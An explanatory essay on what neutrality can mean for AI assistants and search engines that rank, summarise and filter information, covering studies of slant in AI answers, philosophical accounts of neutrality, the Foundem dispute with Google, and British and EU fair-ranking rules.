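# What neutrality can mean for AI systems that rank, summarize and filter information

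## What it means to call a curating system neutral

A curating system is any system that ranks, summarizes or filters information for a reader. Examples include search engines, news apps, spam filters and AI assistants. Ranking puts items in an order, and because readers look mostly at the top, the order determines much of what they see. Filtering removes items or moves them out of the way, as a spam filter does with email. Summarizing replaces several documents with one new text in the system's own words. An AI assistant that answers a question about the news usually does all three.

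People who use, build and regulate these systems often ask for neutrality. In July 2025 the White House ordered "ideologically neutral" AI for government contractors, and AI companies have tuned their models using neutrality tests. But *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) points out that it is still unclear how to define political neutrality for an AI model. Meanwhile, the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) found that 10% of people across its international survey use AI chatbots for news every week, up from 7% a year earlier, though only 1% call AI their main source. Many readers will see only the answer. *Answer Bubbles* (Huang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) cites a Pew Research study in which people who saw an AI summary on Google clicked a source inside it in only 1% of visits.

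### From question to answer

In 2019 the Republican Dan Bishop won a special election for a North Carolina seat in the US House of Representatives. Allegations of illegal ballot harvesting (collecting other people's absentee ballots) had voided the 2018 result. President Trump held a rally for Bishop the day before the vote. Suppose a reader asks an AI assistant how Trump's support affected the outcome.

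The assistant first decides whether to search the web. If it does, it retrieves a set of documents, ranks them and passes the top few to a language model, which writes an answer with citations. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a survey of research on how publishers get their pages into AI answers, describes this sequence formally. In its model, the result also depends on the reader's language, location, history and account, the time of the query, and chance, so two people who type the same words can get different answers.

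An assistant's search queries can introduce a slant before it has fetched anything. More elaborate assistants write their own queries, read the results and search again until they have an answer, as *Exploring LLM biases to manipulate AI search overview* (2026) describes. A query about Trump's rally will return different articles from a query about turnout in the district. *The Popular Get More Popular* (2026) found that AI search engines often put well-known brand names into their queries before fetching any pages, and that they favored market leaders as much with web search on as with it off. Well-known politicians might benefit in the same way, but the study tested only product recommendations.

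*Masking or Mitigating?* (2026) builds on earlier research showing that retrieval software favors documents that are short, give an answer early and repeat the words of the query, even over documents that contain the evidence. These biases aren't political, but they could still place a brief item on the rally above a long investigation of the ballots. Having a language model rewrite the query cut the biases by 54% overall, but this failed under adversarial conditions.

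Systems also differ in the sources they choose. Huang and colleagues put 11,000 real search queries to several systems. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, with web search, cited a median of three sources per answer, and only a quarter of its hundred most-cited sites were also among the top hundred in ordinary Google results. Social media and forums made up 0.1% of its citations, compared with 13.4% of Google's links. The names of the outlets may explain part of this kind of gap. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) tests for this by asking a model to act as a news editor and pick one of three articles on the same topic, each labeled with its source. A model that changes its pick when only the name changes is responding to the outlet's reputation, which is compatible with some definitions of neutrality but not others.

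Ranking documents also filters them, because only the top few reach the language model. The order of those few may matter too. *Fairness-Aware Retrieval Optimization for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) controls how far the document at each position leans toward one group or another, and fits a linear model of how that lean carries over into the answer. The method then picks the most relevant documents that keep the answer's predicted lean under a fixed ceiling, which somebody has to choose.

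The last step is writing the answer. To remove the earlier sources of slant, Lai, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Can RAG-Based QA Stay Neutral?*, gave each system one left-leaning, one center and one right-leaning article on the same event. For the Bishop question, the NBC News article discussed the ballot scandal and the unusually long campaign, while the Fox News article described Trump's rally. The AI answer led with the rally and the energy it gave Republicans, and covered the scandal only with a passing mention of past controversies. Some of that emphasis follows from the question, which was about Trump. But across 1,907 questions, the systems repeated slanted facts from some sides more than from others. The study counts a fact as slanted if only one side's article reports it and including it may sway the reader. The side that gained most changed from one generation of models to the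 next, so the study doesn't support the idea of a fixed lean to the left or right. The labels are also uncertain, because human annotators agreed only moderately on which facts were slanted.

Tone can also shift. Huang and colleagues found that tentative words such as "maybe" and "perhaps" were 40% rarer in the OpenAI model's answers when it searched the web than when it did not. They were 60% rarer in Google's AI summaries, but those come from a different model, so search alone may not explain the larger drop. Words expressing certainty also became rarer, but by less. The comparison is with a model answering from memory, so it does not show whether the cited articles were more cautious than the summaries.

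### Making "neutral" a definite claim

The claim that a system is neutral is incomplete until one specifies which parties it is neutral between and in what respect. One also has to specify whether the neutrality lies in the reasons behind a rule, the treatment it gives or its results, and which state of affairs serves as the baseline for measuring departures.

An Icelandic case shows how these additions can change whether a system counts as neutral. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (2026) examined 287 answers that an AI information service wrote from web searches. Of the 153 citations that the study could match to outlets in a national media survey, 57% went to outlets whose audiences lean right. The parties here are outlets with left-leaning and right-leaning audiences, the respect is citations, the place to look is the results, and the baseline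 is the politics of the population. Against that baseline, there is a modest tilt. If the baseline is instead the news that Icelanders actually use, the most striking departure is that the service never cited RÚV, the public broadcaster and the country's most widely used news source. If the baseline is the articles that the search tool could reach, there might be no departure at all. The audience's politics are also an imperfect guide to what a given article contains.

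The choice of parties can matter just as much. Phillips-Brown (2024), in *Algorithmic neutrality*, imagines a newspaper that can interview only one of six presidential candidates, two Democrats and four Republicans, and decides by lot. If it draws among the candidates, each has one chance in six, but a Republican gets the interview two times in three. If it draws between the parties, each party has an even chance, but each Democrat then has one chance in four and each Republican one in eight. The newspaper can be neutral between candidates or between parties, and no lottery makes it both. (Phillips-Brown uses the case to argue that neutral search ranking is impossible.)

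It also matters whether the claim is about one answer or many. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) lists refusal to answer as one way to approximate neutrality in a single response. It adds that a model which refuses only one side's questions becomes biased as a system, even though each refusal alone favors nobody.

Choosing a baseline is the hardest part of defining neutrality, and the philosopher Joseph Raz thought the problem had no solution. In his example, described in Iwasa's *The Impossibility of Political Neutrality* (2010), Somalia and Ethiopia are at war. Uruguay trades with neither, but could supply a useful commodity that only one of them lacks. If failing to help counts as hindering, Uruguay must start sending supplies to stay neutral. On the ordinary understanding, sending them would end its neutrality. Raz concluded that there are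 always several baselines, that they lead to conflicting verdicts and that reason cannot choose between them. Wojciech Sadurski replied that the warring parties' rational expectations about outside help determine the right baseline. Iwasa answers that expectations vary with the assumptions people start from. A news app that has never carried a certain outlet faces the same problem. Leaving the outlet out changes nothing compared with yesterday's line-up, but it is an exclusion compared with a list of all working news outlets.

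Raz also wrote in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that neutrality "can be a matter of degree", and Fisher and colleagues build on this remark. They argue that full political neutrality is impossible but that developers can approximate it to different degrees. Iwasa reads the same book as denying that a state can even approximate neutrality. The two readings can be reconciled, because degrees of neutrality make sense once people have agreed on a baseline. If the baseline is an even split, 57% is closer to it than 80%, but the idea of degrees doesn't help people choose that baseline.

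Iwasa also points out that it can be arithmetically impossible to be equally far from what everyone wants. If one person wants –4 units of some good and another wants 6, a supply of 1 is equally far from both. But if a third person wants exactly 1, no amount is equally far from all three. Iwasa notes that a supply of 1,000 comes close, but nobody wants it. It comes close only in proportion, because the distances are 1,004, 994 and 999, which differ by more in absolute terms than the distances from a supply of 1 (5, 5 and 0). Similarly, an assistant that refuses every political question treats users roughly equally, but only by giving none of them the answer they want.

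### Aim, treatment and effect

The most careful work on where to look for neutrality comes from a debate about the state. Many liberal philosophers hold that a government should be neutral between "conceptions of the good", meaning rival ideas of how to live. In *Liberal Neutrality*, Patten (2012) separates a state's intentions, the policy it adopts, and the effects it can expect that policy to have. One can ask the state to be neutral in any of the three.

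Neutrality of aim rules out any policy whose purpose is to make one conception of the good more or less successful. A related idea, neutrality of justification, rules out basic reasons for a policy that rest on a judgment of a conception's worth. Aims are hard to check because officials may have mixed motives and do not always reveal them. For this reason, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy*, some philosophers prefer to examine the justifications that officials give in public. Outsiders have the same difficulty checking a company's aims when it changes its ranking formula.

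Patten makes a different objection, that neutrality of aim permits too much. A government might establish the majority religion purely to strengthen its own authority, with no view about whether the religion is true. The policy plainly would not be neutral, despite its neutral aim. Similarly, a news app might promote one party's coverage only because it keeps people reading.

A policy is not neutral in effect if, relative to a baseline, it leaves some conceptions of the good more successful than others without making up the difference. Almost every policy fails this test. Patten, drawing partly on Kymlicka's *Liberal individualism and liberal neutrality* (1989), points out that even basic freedoms make unpopular ways of living harder to sustain, because people are free to leave them. Liberals do not think they owe anyone compensation for that. Raz's main definition is stricter still because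 it covers aim as well as effect. A neutral party must help or hinder both sides equally and must do so for the sake of that equality.

Patten instead proposes neutrality of treatment, which requires policies to be equally accommodating, as measured by what the state puts in. A philanthropist with two worthy projects can treat them equally by giving them equal sums, or aim for equal effect by giving whatever sums would make them equally successful. Similarly, a town that opens a field to any team that signs up treats softball and cricket players alike, but the results are very unequal if there are many softball players and too few cricketers to form two teams.

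This conception suits curating systems because outsiders can often observe how a system handles an item even when they cannot see why. As Patten acknowledges, it needs a measure of input that is independent of results. Such a measure is easy to find for money, but an AI answer could give two parties equal numbers of words, equal numbers of citations or equally prominent places, and an answer that is equal on one of these measures can be unequal on another.

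### Three conceptions for curating systems

A system is procedurally neutral if it applies the same rule to every item and excludes certain factors from consideration. A search engine meets this definition if it scores every page by one formula and ignores whether the site buys advertising. *Corporate Loyalty* (2026) applies the idea to AI models. The excluded factor there is the developer's self-interest, so a model should not play down a controversy because it involves the company that built it.

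Viewpoint neutrality means treating opposing positions on a contested question equivalently. An assistant is neutral in this sense if it argues for a higher minimum wage as readily and as well as it argues against one. Someone still has to decide which questions are contested and which positions are serious enough to treat this way.

Under source-based neutrality, the output follows the available sources by a stated rule. If eight of ten reports blame a flood on a failed dam and two blame the rain, a proportional summary gives the dam about four-fifths of the space. A rule of equal shares would give each explanation half. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) had AI models judge encyclopedia articles by a proportional standard based on Wikipedia's policy, along with requirements about tone and separating fact from opinion.

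A third kind of rule weights sources by reliability. *NewsBench* (2026) sorts the sources in AI news answers into six types, from primary documents to informal material, flags outlets under state control, and converts the result into a score from 0 to 100. Although the conversion is mechanical, flagging an outlet requires judgment, and placing Al Jazeera in the same category as Russia's RT and China's Xinhua is open to dispute.

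Procedural neutrality restricts the reasons a system can act on and requires uniform treatment, and the other two conceptions mostly concern treatment. None of the three requires equal results. Outcome neutrality, the counterpart of neutrality of effect, is the separate demand that the groups compared end up with equal results, whatever the procedure.

### Accuracy, fairness and balance

A neutral system can be inaccurate. Phillips-Brown recalls that in December 2016 Google's top result for a query asking whether the Holocaust happened was a neo-Nazi page denying it. The page was relevant to the query, so a system that ranked by relevance alone could put it first without favoring anyone. In the research by Lai and colleagues, an accurate answer can still fail to be neutral, because the choice of which true statements to include can skew it.

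Neutrality also differs from fairness. Phillips-Brown treats neutrality as a descriptive notion, about which considerations play a role, and fairness as a moral one. Iwasa retells an example that Raz borrowed from Alan Montefiore, in which two children each ask their father to take their side in a quarrel. If he stays out of it, or helps both equally, the older and stronger child wins. He has been neutral, but the younger child has good reason to call this unfair. The same complaint may apply to a ranking rule that treats a national newspaper and a new local site identically.

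Balance usually means giving two sides similar space. It is one way to apply viewpoint neutrality, but it conflicts with any source-based rule that follows the weight of the evidence. When nearly all the evidence supports one side, equal space makes the two sides look equally well supported, an error called false balance.

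## Foundem and the argument that search ranking cannot be neutral

The demand for neutral search rankings grew out of a dispute over Foundem, a small British price-comparison site that Adam and Shivaun Raff started in 2005. On June 26, 2006, Google changed its search algorithm, and Foundem fell from the top three results to positions in the 70s, as Phillips-Brown recounts. The site still ranked near the top on Yahoo and Microsoft's search engine. But few people look past the first page of Google's results, and Foundem never recovered from the loss of visitors.

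The Raffs had trouble finding out what had gone wrong. Site owners could ask Google to reconsider a ranking, but according to The Hindu, the form's wording made it clear that Google assumed they had tried to game its system. When The Register (2009) asked for the company's search guidelines, a spokesman pointed to a page of tips for website owners, which ended with a list of deceptive practices to avoid. Shivaun Raff checked the list and said Foundem used none of them. The page gave little idea of how Google judged quality. In its more specific guidelines for advertisers, Google told them to send people to a page where they could buy the product, not one describing several products. Even a good price-comparison site could easily fail that rule, but the rule applied to ads and may not have affected the unpaid results.

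The Raffs responded with a campaign for "search neutrality". In 2009 the campaign defined this as the principle that search engines should have no editorial policy except to base their results solely on relevance. In a New York Times op-ed that December, Adam Raff called on the US communications regulator to enforce search neutrality alongside net neutrality, the rule that internet carriers must treat all traffic alike. He also attacked Google for putting its own maps and weather services at the top of its results. (The Raffs' complaint to the EU later contributed to a large fine against Google.) *Search Neutrality ≠ Net Neutrality*, a reply from Princeton's center for technology policy, CITP, rejected the analogy. One difference is that a carrier with enough capacity can deliver every page its customers ask for, but a search engine cannot put every page first.

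### Eight meanings of search neutrality

In *Some Skepticism About Search Neutrality*, the law professor James Grimmelmann (2010) found eight meanings that advocates had given the term and concluded that none would lead to sensible regulation. He argued that search always involves guessing what very different people want, while a regulator needs an objective standard.

The most literal meaning of neutrality is equality, the idea that search engines shouldn't differentiate among websites at all. Grimmelmann considers this incoherent because people use search engines to tell websites apart.

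Objectivity is the idea that some results are correct and others incorrect, and that search engines should return only the correct ones. Foundem's high rank on Yahoo seemed to show that Google had made a mistake. Grimmelmann replies that one could equally well call Yahoo's ranking the mistake, in a passage quoted by the law professor Eric Goldman (2011) in *Grimmelmann on "Search Neutrality"*. This is a good reply, but the comparison is still useful evidence. Foundem fell on the day the algorithm changed and kept its place on two rival search engines, so the site's quality probably hadn't suddenly declined. The comparison doesn't show whether Google had found a better way to judge websites or a way to favor itself.

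Grimmelmann also fears that a legal standard of correctness would dictate what people may see. He notes that critics attacked Google both for showing antisemitic sites to Americans who searched for "jew" and for not showing them to Germans. Some users want to read such sites and others don't, so no single list is correct for everyone.

Under a third meaning of neutrality, which concerns bias, search engines must not distort the information landscape. According to The Technium's *No Search Neutrality, Please*, a blog post that goes through Grimmelmann's essay point by point, he answers that the web is already heavily commercial and full of spam, and that a search engine that added no bias of its own would reproduce the commercialism and spam. This is another version of the baseline problem, since the unfiltered web is a poor standard for measuring bias.

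Relevance, in Grimmelmann's list, means that search engines should maximize users' satisfaction. They already compete to do so, and he compares ordering them to try harder to "telling a boxer to punch harder". Matt Cutts, who worked for Google but was giving a personal opinion, singled out this line for praise in *An interesting essay on search neutrality*. Grimmelmann objects that the standard is too vague for a regulator to enforce, which leaves open whether a search engine could meet it.

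The traffic principle would stop search engines from cutting off websites that depend on a flow of visitors. Foundem had a strong claim here. The Hindu quotes an estimate that shopping sites like it get up to 60% or 70% of their traffic from Google. Grimmelmann answers that no site has a right to keep its position, because search engines revise their rankings over time and guaranteeing a place to established sites would keep better ones from replacing them.

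Grimmelmann takes the next principle, self-interest, more seriously. Under this principle, search engines shouldn't use their rankings to benefit their own business. He cites a BusinessWeek report that the Chinese search engine Baidu demoted websites unless they bought ads. He thinks it is sensible to require search engines to disclose commercial relationships that affect their rankings, but sees this as an ordinary legal norm with no special connection to neutrality.

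Transparency would require search engines to publish their algorithms. Competitors could then copy the algorithms, and spammers could exploit them. Disclosing them only to regulators would avoid this, but regulators would have to understand the effects of small technical details, and Grimmelmann doubts they could. A reader of Grimmelmann's blog post about *Some Skepticism About Search Neutrality* suggested publishing each algorithm after a delay, when it would be less useful to spammers.

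Under the last principle, manipulation, search engines should rank websites only by general rules and never promote or demote one individually. This resembles the uniform rule that procedural neutrality requires. Grimmelmann objects that spammers are always looking for loopholes, and that a search engine needs to act against individual sites to close them quickly.

### The case for some duty of even-handedness

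A commenter on Cutts's post thought Grimmelmann had made his argument too easy by defining the eight principles separately and ignoring how they interact. The criticism has some force. A ban on self-interest is hard to enforce on its own because outsiders can't see why a page's ranking changed, and full transparency on its own helps spammers. But a regulator could forbid a search engine to favor its own services and require it to prove its compliance confidentially to an auditor. This rule would not require equal treatment of all websites or a list of correct results. Grimmelmann's doubts about the competence of regulators would still apply.

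The case for such a duty depends heavily on market power. Phillips-Brown imagines a world with forty search engines, each with less than 3% of the market, where some openly rank their own products above more relevant pages. This might be fair, because people who dislike it can use another search engine. In the real world, Google's rivals can't easily reach customers without Google. Another of Cutts's readers quoted Grimmelmann as acknowledging that the market's structure can make it hard for users to discipline search engines by switching. Grimmelmann thinks antitrust law should deal with this, and he insists that his criticism of search neutrality doesn't mean search engines should be free to do as they like.

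Banning explicit favoritism might not be enough. A third reader pointed out that a search company's employees could use their knowledge of the algorithm to design pages that rank well. The company's services would then rise to the top even if ownership was not a factor in the ranking.

On the other hand, a strict ban on search engines promoting their own services could make search worse. Grimmelmann's *Some Thoughts on Antitrust, Neutrality, and Universal Search* (2012) argues that it makes sense for a general search engine to build specialized services, show their results next to ordinary results and invite people to click through. He thinks users benefit so directly that regulators should be very cautious. Someone who searches for tomorrow's weather probably wants a forecast immediately, and may not care whose it is. A fairer test would be whether the search engine would give the same forecast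 the same place if another company had made it.

### Phillips-Brown's definition

Grimmelmann's main complaint was that nobody had properly defined neutral search. Phillips-Brown offers a definition that starts from examples outside computing. A tour guide whose job is to show tourists the local attractions takes them to shops that pay a kickback. A scientist discards evidence that a virus came from a laboratory, for fear of starting a war. Many photocopiers are designed not to copy banknotes. None of these is neutral, even though the photocopiers' designers had a good reason, because in each case something other than the aim of the activity affects how it is done.

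Values that serve a system's aim are internal to that aim, and all other values are external. An algorithmic system is neutral only if external values play no role in how it delivers its results. A search engine's aim is to give relevant results, so to be neutral it must rank pages by relevance alone. The Raffs' campaign asked for something close to this, and in 2018 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told Congress that the company was already doing much the same.

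A search company could object that its search engine is also meant to make money, which would make profit an internal value. Phillips-Brown answers with a distinction drawn by the philosopher Jessie Munton. Profit may be the company's goal, but it is not part of a search engine's task as such, just as refusing to copy banknotes is not part of a photocopier's task.

The definition also applies to other curating systems. In *Gonzalez v. Google* (2023), the US Supreme Court heard arguments about whether YouTube's recommendations had favored videos supporting the terrorist group ISIS. Justice Clarence Thomas asked whether the algorithm worked the same way for those videos as for videos about cooking pilaf. If the algorithm's aim is to match users' interests, and nothing else affects the recommendations, it passes Phillips-Brown's test in both cases, though its recommendations could still do harm.

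### The impossibility argument

This definition is the first premise of the argument that neutral search is impossible. The second is that relevance has several dimensions. Phillips-Brown names four of them: whether a page is about the search term, how salient its subject is (roughly, how prominent or widely discussed), how similar its subject is to the search term, and how much information the page gives.

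He then imagines a search for "hurricane" with two pages to rank. The first is detailed, explaining how hurricanes form and discussing Hurricane Hortense and forest fires. The second is brief and discusses Hurricane Katrina and tornadoes. The first page is more informative, but the second does better on salience, because Katrina is much better known than Hortense, and on similarity, because a tornado is more like a hurricane than a forest fire is.

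To rank one page above the other, the search engine has to weigh these dimensions against one another, and the order can depend on the weights. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the detailed page scores 0.9 for informativeness and 0.2 for salience, that the brief page scores 0.3 and 0.9, and that no other dimensions count. If salience has weight *w* and informativeness has weight 1 − *w*, the detailed page totals 0.9 − 0.7*w* and the brief page 0.3 + 0.6*w*. The detailed page comes first if *w* is below about 0.46, and the brief page if it is above.

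The third premise is that no weighting is privileged. Phillips-Brown compares relevance to skill at basketball. If Jack dribbles better than Nashid but shoots worse, there may be no answer to who is the better player. They aren't equally good either, because if they were, a slight improvement in one of them would make that player the better one, and here it might not. They are incomparable, and so are the two pages. Since relevance can't determine the pages' order, something else has to, and by the first premise the search engine is not neutral.

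Philosophers disagree about the third premise. Some hold that things are always comparable, even when they differ along several dimensions. If that is right, there is a fact about which page is more relevant, and a search engine that ranked pages accordingly could be neutral. This would be little help to the people who build search engines unless they could discover how to weight the dimensions correctly.

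The economist Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem, a result in voting theory, also supports the argument. The Technium cites it when comparing search rankings to elections, and the comparison is closer if one treats each dimension of relevance as a voter who ranks all the pages. Suppose there are at least three pages, and the combined ranking must put one page above another whenever every dimension does. Suppose also that the order of any two pages may depend only on how the dimensions rank those two. Arrow proved that the only method that always meets these conditions is to let one dimension decide everything. Search engines can avoid this by giving pages numerical scores that are comparable across dimensions, as in the hurricane example, but then someone has to choose how much weight each dimension gets.

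### Can the searcher's purpose settle the weighting?

An obvious objection is that the right weighting depends on what the searcher wants. In a story Phillips-Brown discusses, a priest asked the bank robber Willie Sutton why he robbed banks, and Sutton replied that he did it because that was where the money was. The priest wanted to know why Sutton stole at all, but Sutton explained why he chose banks. If both men typed the same question into a search engine, the priest would need pages about Sutton's character, and Sutton would need pages about the rewards and risks of bank robbery.

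Phillips-Brown accepts that relevance depends on purpose and that some purposes settle the weighting completely, but he denies that all do. The argument needs only one exception to succeed, such as a child's search for "hurricanes" out of curiosity, with no particular question in mind. The child's purpose doesn't favor results about Katrina over results about the physics of storms.

A child who wants to explore is probably better served by a varied set of pages than by ten about Katrina. Even an exploratory purpose therefore rules out some weightings, though it doesn't determine which page should come first. A search engine could also learn its weights from past users' clicks, but its designers would then have to decide how much the majority's habits should count for a user with unusual interests.

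Choosing a weighting at random doesn't make the ranking neutral either, according to Phillips-Brown, because somebody has to decide which weightings to include in the draw, as with the newspaper's lottery among presidential candidates. It is less clear that this decision must involve an external value. The engineers might just choose the lottery that is easiest to program. If convenience counts as an external value, the argument succeeds, but it shows only that something besides relevance must affect the ranking, and that need not be political or commercial.

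### Two kinds of bias

Phillips-Brown divides what an earlier version of the paper called "external-values bias" into two kinds. Overriding bias occurs when an external value causes a search engine to rank a less relevant page above a more relevant one. Supplementing bias occurs when two pages are incomparable in relevance and an external value determines which ranks higher.

Only supplementing bias is inevitable. On every dimension, pages about the basketball player LeBron James are more relevant to a search for his name than Phillips-Brown's own academic website is, and nothing forces a search engine to rank that website above them. So it makes sense to complain about overriding bias even if perfect neutrality is impossible. It also makes sense to complain about which values supplement relevance, though not about the fact that some value does.

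Overriding relevance and supplementing it can each be good or bad. A search engine that refuses to show child sexual abuse material overrides relevance for a good reason. When someone searches for "suicide", pages that describe methods and pages that try to dissuade the reader may be incomparable in relevance. An operator that ranks the dissuading pages first supplements relevance with the value of saving lives.

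Foundem's fall could have come from either kind of bias, or from neither. Google may have pushed the site below less relevant pages to protect its own shopping service, which would be overriding bias. The EU alleged this about Google's treatment of rival shopping sites. Or Google may have given more weight to salience, which tends to hurt small businesses even if nobody intends it. The new algorithm could also have been better at recognizing relevance. Foundem's rank would look the same in all these cases, so telling them apart requires evidence from inside the company.

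### Neutrality with a declared weighting

The argument that search ranking cannot be neutral applies to what Phillips-Brown calls global neutrality, which excludes all external values. It does not rule out local neutrality, which excludes only certain kinds of values, such as political values or the operator's financial interests. Local neutrality is a form of procedural neutrality that specifies what must be excluded, and Google could promise it if the Raffs demanded it.

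A search engine could also declare its weighting. The choice of weights would still reflect external values, but an auditor could check whether the search engine ranked every page by those weights alone. In the hurricane example, a declared *w* of 0.3 puts the detailed page first, and any other order would be a violation. Publishing the exact weights would help spammers, as Grimmelmann warned, so a search engine might have to give them to the auditor in confidence and publish only a general description.

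Neither approach prevents a system from favoring one side through its choice of weights. Phillips-Brown imagines a small "P Party" that struggles for public attention. A search engine with no political motives gives salience a high weight, which pushes pages about the party down and makes it even harder for the party to get attention. The party has a legitimate complaint, because the search engine could just as well have given salience less weight. A "Q Party" would have no such complaint if its pages were less relevant under every weighting.

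An auditor could check how much a ranking depends on its weighting by recomputing it under a range of reasonable weightings and seeing whose position changes. If a party or company stays near the bottom under all of them, the choice of weighting doesn't explain its low position. If its position varies widely, the operator should have to explain the weighting it chose. People would still disagree about which weightings are reasonable, but that is a narrower question than whether the ranking is neutral.

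### One answer instead of a list

Phillips-Brown says, without elaborating, that the argument also applies to AI search engines that answer a query directly. The premises do seem to apply there. An assistant given the query "hurricane" has to decide whether to begin with how storms form or with Katrina, and how much to write about each.

An assistant faces two further problems that Phillips-Brown describes in other systems. The first is how to weigh multiple aims. Courts use algorithms that combine the risk that a defendant will commit another crime with the risk that they will fail to appear for trial, and neither aim determines how much the other should count. An AI answer is supposed to be relevant, accurate and reasonably short, and these aims can conflict too. The second problem is arbitrary thresholds. A system that sorts children in foster care by their risk of abuse needs a cutoff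 for "high risk", but the system's aim doesn't supply one. An assistant likewise needs a cutoff for which facts are relevant enough to include, whereas a ranked list can continue to the next page.

The definition is harder to apply to an assistant. There is a standard view of what search engines are for, but people use assistants to find facts, get advice and make decisions. If a company says its assistant is meant to be helpful, it could describe many values as internal to that purpose, and the distinction between internal and external values would rule out much less.

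The choice of weighting also matters more when a system gives only one answer. In 2006 a determined shopper could still find Foundem among the results ranked in the 70s. An assistant that recommends a single price-comparison site leaves out the others, even if several were incomparable with the one it chose.

Unlike a list, an assistant can ask what the user wants to know, which would have distinguished the priest's question from the bank robber's. Asking would help the curious child less, because the child has no particular question about hurricanes and would still depend on the assistant to decide where to start. An assistant can also explain how it chose. For example, it could tell a shopper that it preferred sites that cover more sellers and that another site updates its prices more often. This would declare the weighting behind a single answer, but the explanation would need checking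 because it may not match what produced the choice.

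## British and European rules against discriminatory search ranking

On June 17, 2026, Britain's competition regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), imposed a fair ranking requirement on Google, which made part of what the Raffs had campaigned for a binding rule. The CMA had designated Google the previous October as having "strategic market status" in search, which allows the regulator to set rules for the company's conduct. Google has until December 17, 2026 to comply, according to the CMA's explainer, *Fair ranking conduct requirement* (2026).

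The European Union adopted a similar rule through a competition case that Foundem helped to start. Both rules are attempts at procedural neutrality. The British rule mostly limits what Google may take into account, while European officials compare how prominently Google displays its own services and those of other companies.

### Excluded factors in the British rule

The core of the British rule is paragraph 4 of the CMA's *Notice under section 19(1) of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act*. Google must "apply objective and non-discriminatory criteria" when it ranks and presents unpaid results. It may not consider whether a publisher, meaning anyone who puts content on the web:

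- advertises on Google;
- has any other commercial or contractual arrangement with Google;
- has opted out of letting Google use its content in AI search features, or in services other than search; or
- has exercised contractual or statutory rights against Google.

Google must also apply "the same, objective criteria" to its own products and services as to equivalent ones from other companies.

The rule covers AI Overviews (the summaries Google shows with its search results) and AI Mode (its conversational version of search). It applies to how Google ranks sources inside these features and where it places ordinary results relative to them. It doesn't cover ads, so it would not stop Google from putting more of them above everything else. Several companies asked the CMA to include ads because paid and unpaid results are increasingly hard to tell apart, but the CMA declined.

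The opt-out factor is awkward to apply to AI features. CCIA (2026), a technology industry group, pointed out in its response to the draft that publishers who opt out of AI features will naturally be less prominent in them, and asked for the rules to state clearly that this is allowed. The sensible reading is that a publisher that opts out may lose its place in the AI summary but not in the ordinary results.

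Google also won an exemption for new features. For up to six months after launching one in the UK, it can depart from the duty to treat its own services like everyone else's, but only as far as needed to learn how useful the feature is and where it belongs on the page. The exclusion of the four factors still applies during this period. The CMA's *Fair Ranking Conduct Requirement* (2026), which gives the reasons for the rule, records that Google wanted the exemption to cover improvements to existing features and to be extendable by simply notifying the regulator. The CMA requires its approval for both. A company that launches features often could still have one under exemption much of the time, depending on what the CMA accepts as new.

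### Notice and complaints

Google must give 30 business days' notice of a change that publishers can respond to, such as a new spam policy. It must give at least 15 business days' notice of a change that publishers can't do anything specific about, if the change may shift rankings significantly and Google can explain it. The CMA's example of this second kind is BERT, a language model that Google introduced in 2019 to interpret queries better. Google does not have to reveal information that would help people manipulate its results, which answers part of Grimmelmann's objection to transparency.

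Publishers can complain if a change harms a British market in a way its stated purpose doesn't explain. If at least 50 publishers complain within 30 business days, Google must pass the details to the CMA. A publisher that Google has manually penalized can ask Google to reconsider, and one that Google has manually removed from its index can also use an outside dispute process.

These procedures would have done little for Foundem. It might have had three weeks' warning in 2006, but the procedures for manual penalties would not have applied, because an algorithm demoted it. The CMA also excludes feedback that is solely about one publisher's rank relative to another's. Foundem could have told the regulator that it suspected a breach of paragraph 4, but it could not have seen the evidence.

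### What "objective" leaves open

LoveHoney Group, an online retailer, complained that the draft did not define "objective". Other companies asked for criteria that outsiders could verify. The CMA replied that the plain meaning of the word was clear enough.

The plain meaning rules out favoritism and whim, but it doesn't determine which criteria Google should use or how to weight them. The CMA's *Fair ranking CR interpretative notes* give relevance, quality and user context as examples. If Phillips-Brown is right that no weighting of the dimensions of relevance is privileged, many rankings could be equally objective. Google might give extra weight to hotel results with live prices and an interactive map. Even if it applied that criterion identically to every company, its own hotel service would do well.

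The CMA also leaves unclear whether the four excluded factors are the only ones. The notice introduces them with "This means", as if the list were complete, but in its published reasons the CMA tells Google to ignore "irrelevant or unfair considerations, including" factors from the list. Dislike of a publisher's politics isn't on the list. The broader wording would probably forbid Google from considering it, but on the narrower reading Google could argue that paragraph 4 does not address it.

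There is also no threshold for how much unequal treatment is too much. The CMA's *Proposed Fair Ranking CR roundtable summary* records a publisher's concern that even small losses of traffic could seriously harm small businesses, and the regulator's reply that it had not identified any thresholds.

The CMA originally proposed an initial independent audit of Google's ranking processes. Several publishers supported this. Google called it unnecessary and offered to lead an audit itself, and CCIA argued that search changes too quickly for outside audits to work well. The CMA dropped the proposal, at least for now. Google must instead submit an implementation plan, then compliance reports every six months for the first year and normally annually after that. The CMA's *Fair ranking CR compliance reporting notice* requires Google to describe the methods and results of any audits it has arranged.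 The CMA can still demand data, commission expert reports or open an investigation, but the rule doesn't guarantee that anyone outside Google will test a ranking.

### From Google Shopping to the Digital Markets Act

In June 2017 the European Commission fined Google €2.42 billion for abusing its dominance in search. Google had placed its own price-comparison results at or near the top of the page, with pictures and prices. It had also used algorithms that could demote rival comparison sites but did not apply to its own service. On average, even the highest-ranked rival appeared only on the fourth page of results. The Commission ordered Google to give rival comparison services equal treatment, using the same processes and methods to position and display them as it used for its own. Google responded by letting rivals bid against its own shopping service for places in its shopping box.

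The EU's Court of Justice upheld the fine in September 2024, but said that whether a dominant company breaks competition law by favoring its own products depends on the circumstances. In this case, comparison sites depended heavily on visitors from Google, users mostly clicked on the top results, and the sites had no good way to replace the lost traffic.

The Digital Markets Act, an EU law for the largest platforms, removed the need to prove such circumstances in each case. Since March 2024, its Article 6(5) has prohibited Google from ranking its own services more favorably than similar services from other companies. On July 23, 2026, the European Commission found that Google had broken this rule and fined it €460 million. The decision, *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.7.2026* (2026), covers shopping, flights, trains, hotels, local places, Google Maps, translation, sports results and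 games.

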